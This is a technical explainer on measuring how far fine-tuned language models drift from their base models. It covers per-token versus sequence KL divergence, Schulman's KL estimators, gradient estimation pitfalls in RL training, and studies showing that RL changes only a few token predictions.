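# Per-token and whole-sequence measures of how far fine-tuned language models drift from their base models

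## Why small differences per token multiply over a long text

A language model is a program that uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and these probabilities make up the next-token distribution. To generate text, the program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

Pretraining on a very large collection of text produces a base model. Further training turns it into a fine-tuned model, which answers questions, follows instructions or reasons at length. This further training may be supervised fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks something definite, such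 as the answer to a mathematics problem.

Measuring single tokens, complete outputs, or how often some kind of behavior occurs can give seemingly contradictory answers about how far fine-tuning moves a model. A fine-tuned model may differ very little from its base at each token and still write long texts that the base model would almost never write, because small differences in token probabilities multiply over the length of a text.

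### From token probabilities to the probability of a text

Write y for a text with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and hₜ for the prefix at position t, meaning the prompt plus all tokens before that position. A base model B gives the text this probability:

B(y) = B(y₁ | h₁) × B(y₂ | h₂) × … × B(end | prompt and whole text)

The last factor in the product is the probability of stopping. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, treat the end of a text as one more symbol the model can generate, so texts of every length belong to a single distribution. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, pad short texts with repeated end symbols to a common maximum length. Each padding symbol has probability 1, so the padding doesn't change the product.

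A product of many numbers just below 1 shrinks quickly. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) ran an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* through Llama 3.1 8B, which had evidently memorized it. The model gave the actual next token a probability of about 99% on average. At that rate, the probability of matching 100 tokens in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the researchers conclude that text sampled from the model would diverge from the excerpt after about 100 tokens. For 10,000 tokens, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

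### The log-likelihood ratio and KL divergence

The fine-tuned model F gives the same text its own probability, F(y). Comparing the models on that text means dividing one probability by the other. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log F(y)/B(y) = sum over t of log F(yₜ | hₜ)/B(yₜ | hₜ)

This is the log-likelihood ratio. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability, and 10 nats to a factor of about 22,000. The ratio is positive for texts that the fine-tuned model gives more probability than the base model does, and negative for texts that it gives less.

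The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of this quantity over texts that the fine-tuned model itself generates:

KL(F ‖ B) = average over y drawn from F of log F(y)/B(y)

KL(F ‖ B) is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Reversing the order to KL(B ‖ F) averages over the base model's texts, inverts the probability ratio, and generally gives a different value. The same formula gives the sequence KL when applied to complete outputs and the per-token KL when applied to the next-token distribution after a fixed prefix.

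### The chain rule

An exact identity, the chain rule, connects the two. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, derive it in a few lines for any two models that write token by token. Start from the log-likelihood ratio as a sum over positions and average it over texts from F. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each position can stand alone. The term at position t depends on the prefix and the token at t, and whatever comes later averages out. Now draw the prefix from F first, then the next token from F given that prefix. The average over the next token is, by definition, the per-token KL at that prefix. Hence:

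KL(F ‖ B) = average over y drawn from F of [ sum over t of KL( F(· | hₜ) ‖ B(· | hₜ) ) ]

The sequence KL is the expected sum of the per-token KLs along prefixes sampled from the fine-tuned model. This identity is exact and does not assume that tokens are independent.

Zucchet and Linderman point out that the chain rule always takes the prefixes from the first model in the divergence, and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows the same for both directions. Measuring KL(F ‖ B) token by token on the base model's text, or on a fixed set of human documents, is legitimate, but the sum of those values is not the sequence KL.

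Stopping counts as a token too, but even a large change in length can add little to the sequence KL. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, and its mean response on competition mathematics grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. If each model stopped with a constant probability at every token, this doubling would add only about 0.3 nats to the sequence KL, because both stopping probabilities are tiny and differ very little at any one position.

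The sum also implies that the sequence KL of a text of T tokens is at most T times the largest per-token KL. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use this bound for a model whose probabilities differ slightly between the software that generates text and the software that trains it. With at most 0.0001 nats per token and 4,096 tokens, the total is at most 0.41 nats. A small sequence KL, however, does not limit the largest per-token KL. Li and colleagues imagine two models that differ by 1 nat after one rare prefix and nowhere else. The sequence KL equals the probability of reaching that prefix, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, while the largest per-token KL stays at 1.

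### Ten thousand tokens at 0.01 nats each

A per-token KL divergence of 0.01 nats is about the difference between choosing one of two words 57% of the time and choosing it 50% of the time. If the base model gives the two words equal probability at each position and the fine-tuned model chooses the first 57% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.0098 nats per token. Nobody would notice this difference from a handful of choices.

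A difference of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. A typical output of the fine-tuned model is therefore about e¹⁰⁰ (roughly 3 × 10⁴³) times less probable under the base model than under the fine-tuned one, even though the average factor per token is only about 1.01.

Drift over a whole text is measured by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. The base model's probability alone is not informative, because it is almost zero even for long texts that the base model writes itself. Suppose the base model's entropy, the average negative log-probability of its own next token, is 0.5 nats. A typical 10,000-token sample from it then has a probability near e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, a decimal point followed by more than two thousand zeros. Now suppose the fine-tuned model has the same entropy, and its typical output of that length has a probability near e⁻⁵¹⁰⁰ under the base model.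 The same output has a probability near e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ under the fine-tuned model, and the factor of e¹⁰⁰ between the two probabilities measures the drift.

The 0.5 is an assumption, though a reasonable one. *DeReason* (2026) reports a token entropy of about 2.0 for a base model at the start of reinforcement learning, and about 0.30 for one that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Over 10,000 tokens, an entropy of 2.0 nats per token gives a model's own samples a probability near e⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, while 0.30 nats gives a probability near e⁻³⁰⁰⁰. This is a second reason to distrust absolute probabilities, since they depend on how varied a model's writing is as well as how well a text fits the model.

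### The typical set

A model can keep producing texts that each have a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ because there are about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ such texts. Similarly, a lottery with that many tickets still has a winner every time, so the winner's tiny odds are not evidence of fraud.

In information theory, this collection of texts is called the typical set. Its members have an average negative log-probability per token close to the entropy per token, and for long texts the set holds nearly all of the probability. The single most probable text usually lies outside it. Yang and colleagues describe the set's size with a branching factor, the exponential of the entropy per token. At 0.5 nats the branching factor is about 1.6, as if the model had 1.6 equally good continuations at each step. In their measurements on Llama models, the base model's branching factor was roughly two to five times that of the fine-tuned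 version, and at the opening of a response the difference could be as large as 12 versus 1.2. This means that fine-tuned models tend to have fewer typical texts, each more probable.

The textbook version of this result covers independent symbols or processes whose statistics stay constant over time, and language fits neither description. Mudireddy and colleagues proved a version without those assumptions. They showed that as a model writes a longer text, the gap between the text's average negative log-probability and the average entropy of the next-token distributions the model produced while writing it shrinks to zero. In their tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, text from the model itself stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction. A magazine article and a ChatGPT text were several standard deviations less probable under Llama than predicted.

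The 100 nats measure how unlikely the fine-tuned model's typical set, taken as a whole, is under the base model. In the example, the fine-tuned model has about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ typical texts, and the base model gives each a probability of about e⁻⁵¹⁰⁰, so their total probability under the base model is about e⁻¹⁰⁰. The base model would almost never generate any of them, which is a much stronger claim than that it would almost never generate a particular one.

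### An average of 1 and a typical value near zero

If texts are instead sampled from the base model, the expected value of F(y)/B(y) is exactly 1, provided the base model gives nonzero probability to every text the fine-tuned model can write. The expected value weights each text's ratio by B(y), and B(y) × F(y)/B(y) = F(y), which sums to 1 over all texts.

The typical ratio is nevertheless tiny. In the two-word example, the ratio for one token is 1.14 if the first word comes up (57% against 50%) and 0.86 if the second does. The base model picks them equally often, so the average is exactly 1. But the ratio for a whole text is the product of its per-token ratios, and one of each word gives 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98. After 10,000 tokens with about 5,000 of each word, the ratio is near e⁻⁹⁹. The average stays at 1 because of rare texts in which the first word appears about 57% of the time. The base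 model produces such a text with probability around e⁻⁹⁸, and the ratio for such a text is around e⁹⁸.

In practice nobody would see that average. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, studied how many samples from one distribution are needed to estimate averages under another by reweighting. When the log ratio clusters around its mean, the number needed is about e to the power of the KL divergence. With far fewer samples, the average ratio is very probably below 1. In the two-word example, their bound implies that with e³⁸ texts from the base model (about 3 × 10¹⁶), the average ratio has less than a 4% chance of reaching even one half. Their theorem doesn't settle what happens at sample sizes near the threshold. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes that gap with a necessary and sufficient condition.

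Because the ratio is never negative and averages 1 over texts the base model writes, the probability that it is at least c is at most 1/c. The chance that the base model writes a text with a ratio of e⁷⁰ or more is therefore at most e⁻⁷⁰. This bound requires no assumptions about the text.

### How the mean and the spread grow

The share of the fine-tuned model's output with a ratio that large depends on how widely the log-likelihood ratio scatters around its mean. In the two-word example, the log ratio for one token has a mean of 0.0098 nats and a standard deviation of 0.14 nats, about 14 times the mean. Over a text of T tokens, the mean of the total log ratio grows in proportion to T. If the per-token terms are independent, the variance also grows in proportion to T, so the standard deviation grows only as √T.

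| Tokens | Mean log-likelihood ratio (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 14 |

At 100 tokens, nearly a quarter of the fine-tuned model's texts are more probable under the base model. At 10,000 tokens, about 98% of its texts are more than e⁷⁰ times as probable under the fine-tuned model as under the base model, and the base model gives them a combined probability of at most e⁻⁷⁰. Chatterjee and Diaconis work out the same pattern for repeated biased coin flips, where the log of the probability ratio has a mean proportional to the number of flips and a spread proportional to its square root.

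Tokens in real text depend on each other, but part of the argument still holds. At any prefix, the log ratio of the next token differs from the per-token KL by an amount that averages zero. These deviations are uncorrelated across positions, so their variances still add. The argument can fail for the per-token KL itself, which may change over the course of one text very differently than in another.

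Suppose, as an extreme case, that both models choose between prose and code on the first token, with equal odds. They agree completely in code but differ by 0.02 nats per token in prose. The sequence KL over 10,000 tokens is again 100 nats, but no text has a ratio near e¹⁰⁰. Half of the fine-tuned model's outputs have ratios near e²⁰⁰, and the other half have a ratio of 1. The spread grows in proportion to T here because the first token determines how much the models disagree for the rest of the text. The square-root rule requires such dependence to be weak.

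### When the decay is exponential, and when it stops

The base model's probability falls exponentially relative to the fine-tuned model's only if the per-token KL, averaged over positions, stays above some fixed positive rate as the text gets longer. The models don't have to differ at every token. A KL of 0.25 nats at one position in twenty-five, with none elsewhere, averages 0.01 nats per token, so it has the same effect as 0.01 nats at every position.

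If the per-token KL falls with length, the total can grow much more slowly. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example using paths that cross an n-by-n grid from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, moving up or right at each step. One rule picks uniformly among all possible paths. The other flips a fair coin at each step until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which only one route remains. The two rules differ noticeably only near the end, and the KL divergence of the first from the second grows as half the logarithm of n. For n = 10,000, a path has 20,000 steps, but the total is under 4 nats.

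If drift ends after the opening tokens, the total KL stops growing. Two models that accumulate 2 nats of KL over those tokens have a sequence KL of 2 nats at both 100 and 10,000 tokens, while the average per token falls from 0.02 to 0.0002 nats.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compared two base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, measuring the KL at each token position in responses that the trained versions wrote. The per-token KL peaked within the first two positions and then stayed small. In Olmo-3-7B, training raised the probability of a favored opening built around the word "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. In Qwen3-14B, the probability of an opening with "Alright" rose from 0.04 to 0.58. These are increases of 1.5 and 2.7 nats in log probability. If nothing else had changed, the base models would still write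 any given response with these openings about a fifth and a fifteenth as often as the trained versions, respectively.

Even a small drift per token can add up over a long response. Olmo's responses averaged 6,700 tokens when Wang and colleagues supplied the opening. Over that length, a leftover drift of 0.001 nats per token, too small to see on a plot with a tall peak at the start, would add 6.7 nats, several times what the opening contributes. Zhang and colleagues also found that later positions matter. Along text that mixed the two models' choices, Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version had different top choices at about 4% of positions. Making the base model start with the trained model's first word recovered 35% of the gain in accuracy, and using the trained model's later choices as well recovered another 56%. These shares measure accuracy rather than KL divergence, so they don't show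 how many nats the later positions carry, but they make it unsafe to assume that drift ends with the opening. Checking whether it does requires summing the divergence over all positions, not just measuring the first peak.

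## How the drift is computed from samples

The exact sequence KL is impractical to compute because it averages over every text the fine-tuned model could write, so researchers estimate it from samples. They generate a text with the fine-tuned model and compute the log-probability that each model assigns to every token. Then they subtract the base model's value from the fine-tuned model's at each position and add up the differences. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, implements this procedure in six lines of code. The sum for one text is its log-likelihood ratio, and the average over many texts estimates KL(F ‖ B).

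### Sum, mean and maximum

In a hypothetical text of 1,000 tokens, both models give the chosen token the same probability at 990 positions. At the other 10, the fine-tuned model gives it 7.4 times the base model's probability, a log ratio of 2 nats. The log ratios sum to 20 nats, average 0.02 nats per token and reach a maximum of 2 nats.

Each number alone gives a different impression. Going by the sum, the base model is about 500 million times less likely than the fine-tuned model to write this text. The mean suggests that the models differ by about 2% at each token, which is true of none of the 1,000 positions. The maximum shows that some token became 7.4 times as probable, but not whether this happened once or ten times. Even two of the numbers can match while the third differs:

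| Text | Sum (nats) | Mean (nats) | Maximum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, 10 shifted by 2 nats | 20 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 1,000 tokens, all shifted by 0.02 nats | 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 tokens, 10 shifted by 2 nats | 20 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 100 tokens, 1 shifted by 2 nats | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |

Averaging over several texts adds another ambiguity, because the average can weight each text equally or each token equally. Suppose a reply of 100 tokens and a reply of 10,000 tokens each have a sum of 10 nats. Their per-token means are 0.1 and 0.001, which average to about 0.05. Pooling all 10,100 tokens first gives about 0.002, which is about 25 times smaller.

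### Schulman's three estimators

The 20 nats are the log ratio for one text, while the KL divergence is the average over all texts the fine-tuned model could generate. Suppose that only two words are possible at each of the 10 shifted positions, and that the base model chooses the first word 10% of the time and the fine-tuned model 74% of the time. The first word has a log ratio of 2 nats. The second has a log ratio of −1.24 nats, because its probability fell from 90% to 26%. The text above has the first word in all ten places, which happens in about one in twenty of the fine-tuned model's texts. On average, each position contributes 1.15 nats, so the sequence KL is 11.5 nats. The sum is negative for about one text in 200, although the KL divergence itself cannot be negative.

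To reduce this scatter, Schulman (2020) compared three formulas in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Here r is B/F, the base model's probability for the sampled token or whole text divided by the fine-tuned model's.

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The first, k1, is the log ratio. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over samples from the fine-tuned model is exactly the KL divergence. The estimator k3 adds the term r − 1, where r is B/F. If the fine-tuned model can produce everything the base model can, r averages 1 over the fine-tuned model's texts, so the added term averages zero and k3 is also unbiased. In addition, k3 is never negative, and r − 1 tends to be high when −log r is low, so part of the error cancels.

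The average of k2 is close to the KL divergence only when the two distributions are close. Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of bell curves. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, the bias of k2 was 0.2%, and its standard deviation was 1.4 times the true value, compared with 20 times for k1. At a true KL of 0.5 nats, the bias of k2 was 25%. For bell curves like these, the average of k2 is KL + ½KL², so the relative error is half the KL in nats. At a true KL of 20 nats, the average of k2 is 220 nats, eleven times the true value.

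It therefore matters a great deal whether a program applies the formula to each token or once to the whole text. For the 1,000-token text, the results are:

| Estimator | Applied to each token, then summed | Applied once to the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 20 | 20 |
| k2 | 20 | 200 |
| k3 | 11.4 | 19 |

When applied to each token, k2 equals k1 in this example only by coincidence, because half of 2² is 2. Over all the fine-tuned model's texts, k2 averages 17 nats when applied to tokens and 77 nats when applied to whole texts. The true value is 11.5 nats.

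Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used k2 to measure drift during RLHF. Their formula has no token index, and the appendix does not specify whether the ratio is for one token or a whole answer. The penalty in their training reward uses whole answers, which could run to 256 tokens. Their plots extend to a KL of 150. If that figure is k2 computed on whole answers, and the log ratios are normally distributed as in Schulman's examples, the true KL is about 16 nats. If it is a sum of many small token-level terms, the true KL could be close to 150 nats. Either way, the plotted values are not directly comparable with the 8.4 nats that the same study gives for choosing the best of 12,500 answers, which comes from a separate formula.

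On whole texts, k3 is still unbiased but varies far more. In the two-word example, its standard deviation is nearly 300 nats, compared with 0.1 when applied token by token, because r is about 240,000 in the very rare texts where the fine-tuned model writes the second word in all ten places. Amini and colleagues ran into the same problem with a reference model that was a GPT-2 already fine-tuned on movie reviews, which they trained further to write positive ones. With one sample per prompt, k3 on whole texts gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, while k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability. Missing the rare texts with a huge r would also lower it, since k3 is about 1 nat below k1 when r is close to zero.

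### Using the whole next-token distribution

All three formulas use only the probabilities of the token that the model happened to choose. Both models have computed a probability for every other token as well. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator, named after a theorem in statistics, uses them all. It replaces the log ratio at each position with the exact per-token KL:

estimate = sum over t of [ sum over all tokens v of F(v | hₜ) × log F(v | hₜ)/B(v | hₜ) ]

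The only randomness left is in which prefixes are sampled. The estimate is unbiased by the chain rule, and it can't be negative because none of its terms can be. In the two-word example, it gives 11.5 nats for every text. The extra arithmetic takes little compute compared with running the models, though a program has to work with full distributions instead of one number per token.

In the GPT-2 experiment, Amini and colleagues drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate and k1 both averaged 6.76 nats, but with one sample per prompt, the Rao–Blackwellized estimate had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for k1. This roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of samples would.

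They also offered a proof that the variance can never exceed that of k1, but Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) disproved this with a counterexample in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*. As a simple illustration, suppose the fine-tuned model writes only two texts, each half the time, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.1. Both texts have a log ratio of 1.61 nats, so k1 makes no error. Suppose also that the base model gives the first text's opening word a probability of 0.1 and the second's 0.9, with the second text's later words unlikely enough to keep its total at 0.1. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is then 0.51 nats for the first text and 2.71 for the second. The average is still 1.61, but the estimates vary because the estimator removes differences at the first word that would have canceled the later ones.

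Such cancellation seems uncommon in practice. For KL and related measures, Re and colleagues found lower variance than plain sampling in every configuration they tested. They also propose mixing the two estimates with a fitted weight, and with the best weight the mixture is never worse than k1.

### The gradient of the sequence KL

Training adjusts a model's parameters using a gradient, which gives the rate at which some quantity changes with each parameter. Limiting drift requires the gradient of the sequence KL, but an accurate estimate of the KL doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient.

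A change in the parameters affects the sequence KL in two ways. It changes the next-token distribution after each prefix, and it changes which prefixes the model writes. Many training programs sample a text, compute a KL term at each token and differentiate the sum. By then the text is a fixed list of tokens, so the second effect is lost. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, split the full gradient into two parts:

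∇KL(F ‖ B) = average over y drawn from F of [ sum over t of ∇KLₜ ] + average over y drawn from F of [ sum over t of Lₜ × ∇log F(yₜ | hₜ) ]

The gradient of the whole-sequence KL has two parts at each position t. The first is the gradient of KLₜ, the per-token KL at that position. The second is the gradient of the sampled token's log probability, multiplied by Lₜ, the sum of the log ratios of all later tokens. When training pushes the KL down, the second part makes a token less probable if it leads into passages where the models disagree. Differentiating a sum of per-token terms gives at best the first part.

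In the earlier example of two models that choose between prose and code, the models give the first token the same probabilities and agree throughout code, but accumulate 200 nats of KL over 10,000 tokens of prose. If the fine-tuned model chose prose 49% of the time instead of 50%, the sequence KL would fall by 2 nats, while the KL at the first token would rise by only 0.0002 nats. The first part of the gradient does not favor this change, because the per-token KL at the first token is already zero.

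Tang and Munos describe a second error, which arises when software differentiates the estimators themselves. The gradient of k1 averages to zero, so using k1 as a penalty only adds noise. The gradient of k3 on whole samples is that of KL(B ‖ F), which is the divergence in the wrong direction. Applied token by token to the fine-tuned model's texts, k3 doesn't give the gradient of any divergence between complete outputs. k2 measures the drift of whole texts poorly, but it has exactly the right gradient, and it includes both parts of the gradient when applied to a whole text.

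These errors seem to matter more when the models are further apart. Tang and Munos trained an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, using its starting point as the reference. Differentiating k3 gave similar rewards to using a correct gradient at the same sequence KL, probably because the drift was small. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, which was much further from it at the start. Training with the token-level k3 loss made little progress, while a correct token-level gradient reduced the KL and the full sequence gradient reduced it faster.

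Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared subtracting the penalty from the reward of the sampled text with adding it to the loss and differentiating it. Of the four combinations of these two placements with token-level k1 and k3, only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, and with k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every penalty weight they tried. The common choice of k3 in the loss was stable but produced less accurate models than k1 in the reward. At the lowest weight in this comparison, Qwen scored 61.3% on a mathematics test with k3 in the loss and 64.0% with k1 in the reward. On college physics, which was not part of the training, it scored 42.9% and 50.8%, respectively.

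This accuracy gap is weaker evidence than the collapses. Shah and colleagues compared the two methods at equal penalty weights, which need not produce equal drift. Accuracy fell as the weight rose, so part of the gap may come from one method constraining drift more loosely. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at the same KL, and found little difference.

Including both parts of the gradient doesn't always help. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a Rao–Blackwellized gradient that includes both parts and 18 with the standard sampled gradient. The Rao–Blackwellized models made up 76% of those with the best trade-offs between reward and KL. But *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that training was most stable and results were best with exact per-token KLs on fixed prefixes, a method that leaves out the second part, and that the Rao–Blackwellized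 version brought no measurable gain. That study used one sampled text per prompt, and the second part is noisy because it multiplies each token's gradient by the log ratios of everything that follows. With so few samples, the noise may do more harm than the bias from leaving the second part out.

### Choices to report with any figure

A KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose prefixes it uses, which direction it measures, whether it is a sum or a mean, the sampling temperature, and whether the distributions are full or truncated. For the two models in the running example, these choices change the result as follows:

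| Method | Result (nats) |
|---|---|
| KL(F ‖ B), summed, temperature 1, full distributions | 11.5 |
| The same, as a mean per token | 0.0115 |
| KL(B ‖ F), summed | 9.1 |
| KL(F ‖ B), both models at temperature 0.5 | 36 |
| KL(F ‖ B), fine-tuned model truncated at top-p 0.7 | 23 |
| KL(F ‖ B), base model truncated at top-p 0.9 | infinite |

The text must be sampled from the first model in the divergence. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning library, guarantees k3 only for tokens sampled from that model. On other text, k3 is still nonnegative but does not estimate the KL in either direction. If the texts in the running example are sampled from the base model, k3 averages 12.0 nats, while the two KLs are 11.5 and 9.1 nats.

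Studies also differ in which direction of KL divergence they report. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which KL(B ‖ F), measured on the new task, closely predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model forgot. These values are not interchangeable with the KL(F ‖ B) values that RLHF programs usually record.

Temperature sharpens or flattens a next-token distribution before sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, the fine-tuned model chooses the first word 89% of the time instead of 74%, and the base model chooses it 1.2% of the time instead of 10%, so the KL divergence triples. Sampling at 0.5 but scoring with the original probabilities gives 16 nats, which is not the KL divergence at either temperature.

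Top-p truncation keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold and sets the rest to zero. At a threshold of 0.9, the base model keeps only the second word, which has exactly 90%. The fine-tuned model still uses the first word, which the truncated base model can never produce, and a single such token makes the sum infinite. Estimating the base model's probabilities by counting words in its samples can have the same effect because, as *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) points out, any possible token that has not yet appeared in the samples gets a probability of zero.

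Truncating only the fine-tuned model keeps the KL finite but makes k3 underestimate it. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model always writes the first word, and the KL is 23 nats. Token-level k3 gives only 14, because the base model assigns 90% of its probability at each of the ten positions to a word that never appears in the samples, so r − 1 no longer averages zero. Coste and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 for ordinary generation but turned truncation off during reinforcement learning, so the drift they measured in training was that of the untruncated model.

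## The case for per-token measures: most next-token predictions barely change

The sequence KL between two models can grow simply because a user asks for a longer text, while the per-token average may stay the same. Supporters of the average can fairly argue that it measures how much the model has changed, whereas sequence KL also depends on the length of the output.

A per-token rate also makes it easier to compare models that write at different lengths. In Zhang and colleagues' training run, the mean response length doubled to 6,504 tokens. At a constant 0.01 nats per token, the extra length alone would raise the sequence KL from 32 to 65 nats. Because each per-token value belongs to a position, researchers can also see which predictions training changed, which they can't learn from the sequence total alone.

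These advantages matter because reinforcement learning seems to change a few predictions a great deal and barely change most others. They would be modest if fine-tuning shifted all predictions about equally.

### Where the predictions change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and only loosely limits how far a single update can raise a token's probability. The other was trained with SimpleRL, which is more tightly constrained. Each trained version wrote 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. The researchers then ran the base model on the same answers and compared the two models' next-token distributions at every position.

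They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

JS(F, B) = ½ KL(F ‖ M) + ½ KL(B ‖ M), where M = ½ (F + B)

M is the average of the two models' next-token distributions. The JS divergence is the same in both directions and lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69). It stays finite even if one model rules out a token that the other uses, because M still gives that token some probability. This was useful because the team truncated both distributions at top-p 0.7, which can make the KL divergence infinite.

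In the earlier example, where a word's probability rises from 10% to 74%, the per-token KL is 1.15 nats and the JS divergence is 0.23. For very similar distributions, the JS divergence is about a quarter of the KL.

Under DAPO, more than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero, and under SimpleRL, more than 98% did. Truncation could exaggerate how many positions barely changed. If the base model gives a token a 75% probability and the trained version gives it 99%, truncation at 0.7 leaves only that token in both distributions, so the JS divergence is exactly zero. If there were only one other possible token, the KL between the full distributions would be 0.24 nats. But Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement with estimated full distributions on AIME 2025 and again found that most positions hardly changed.

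On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end. Wang and colleagues had found a similar early peak in other models. The early changes are consistent with the model taking a different approach, and the late ones with it formatting and ending its answer differently. Individual responses followed this pattern less closely, with large changes scattered throughout.

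The positions where predictions changed often held common function words or words that organize reasoning, while predictions of numerals and operators mostly changed little. But the word alone was a poor guide to whether a prediction had changed. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, yet most occurrences of "the" had low divergence.

Even where the models' predictions differed, the trained version's top choice was usually one the base model also ranked highly. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the two models had the same top choice about 30% of the time. The trained version's top choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model gave a probability below 0.01 to only about 5% of DAPO's top choices at these positions, and to almost none of SimpleRL's.

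Fine-tuning can change only a few predictions but change some of them a lot. When the team trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a tighter limit on upward updates, fewer positions changed, but the largest changes were larger.

### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the changed positions account for the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues have the two models write answers together, a method they call cross-sampling. Both models compute a next-token distribution from the problem and the text so far. If the JS divergence between the distributions is above a threshold, the trained version picks the token; otherwise, the base model does. They add the token to the text and repeat the procedure until the answer ends.

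The team also limited how many tokens the trained version could pick. After it had picked, say, ten, the base model finished the answer alone, and the team scored it. They then went back to the point where the base model had taken over and let the trained version pick an eleventh token. In the reverse experiment, the trained version wrote the answer and the base model picked the tokens at high-divergence positions.

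| Test and trained version | Main writer | Tokens changed | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 | 5% | 25.52% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | above 14% |
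| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 | 4.73% | 12.71% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | below 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, replacing about 38 tokens per answer with the SimpleRL model's choices raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to the SimpleRL model's level. Replacing about 29 tokens per answer in the SimpleRL model's output with the base model's choices undid the gain. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of substitutions grew, so no single token explains the difference, though the first few had a measurable effect. Most of the base model's replacements looked reasonable to a human reader, but the answers still went wrong.

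The figure of 38 counts only the tokens that differed from the base model's choice. The trained version picked 75 tokens per answer, but about half matched the ones the base model would have used. The count also depends on the threshold, which the team set between 0.03 and 0.1 for these runs. With a lower threshold, the trained version writes more of the text.

A training experiment in the same study is weaker evidence that these positions are special. The team adjusted DAPO to give a stronger learning signal to tokens whose distributions had recently changed most. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Strengthening the signal for tokens whose distributions had changed least raised accuracy almost as much, to 44.9%.

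### Supervised fine-tuning changes more of the text

Not all fine-tuning produces sparse changes. Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 example answers, most of which contained long reasoning in the style of DeepSeek-R1. This supervised version diverged from the base model at many more positions than the DAPO version did, and these positions were spread throughout the response. It also promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three more often.

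Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar contrast by comparing token ranks. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and others by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model. They then generated text with each trained version, ran the base model on it and compared each token's rank under the two models. The average shift was 0.98 places for the reinforcement learning version and 10.6 for a supervised version. On the MATH-500 test, the KL values for these two versions were 0.084 and 0.372.

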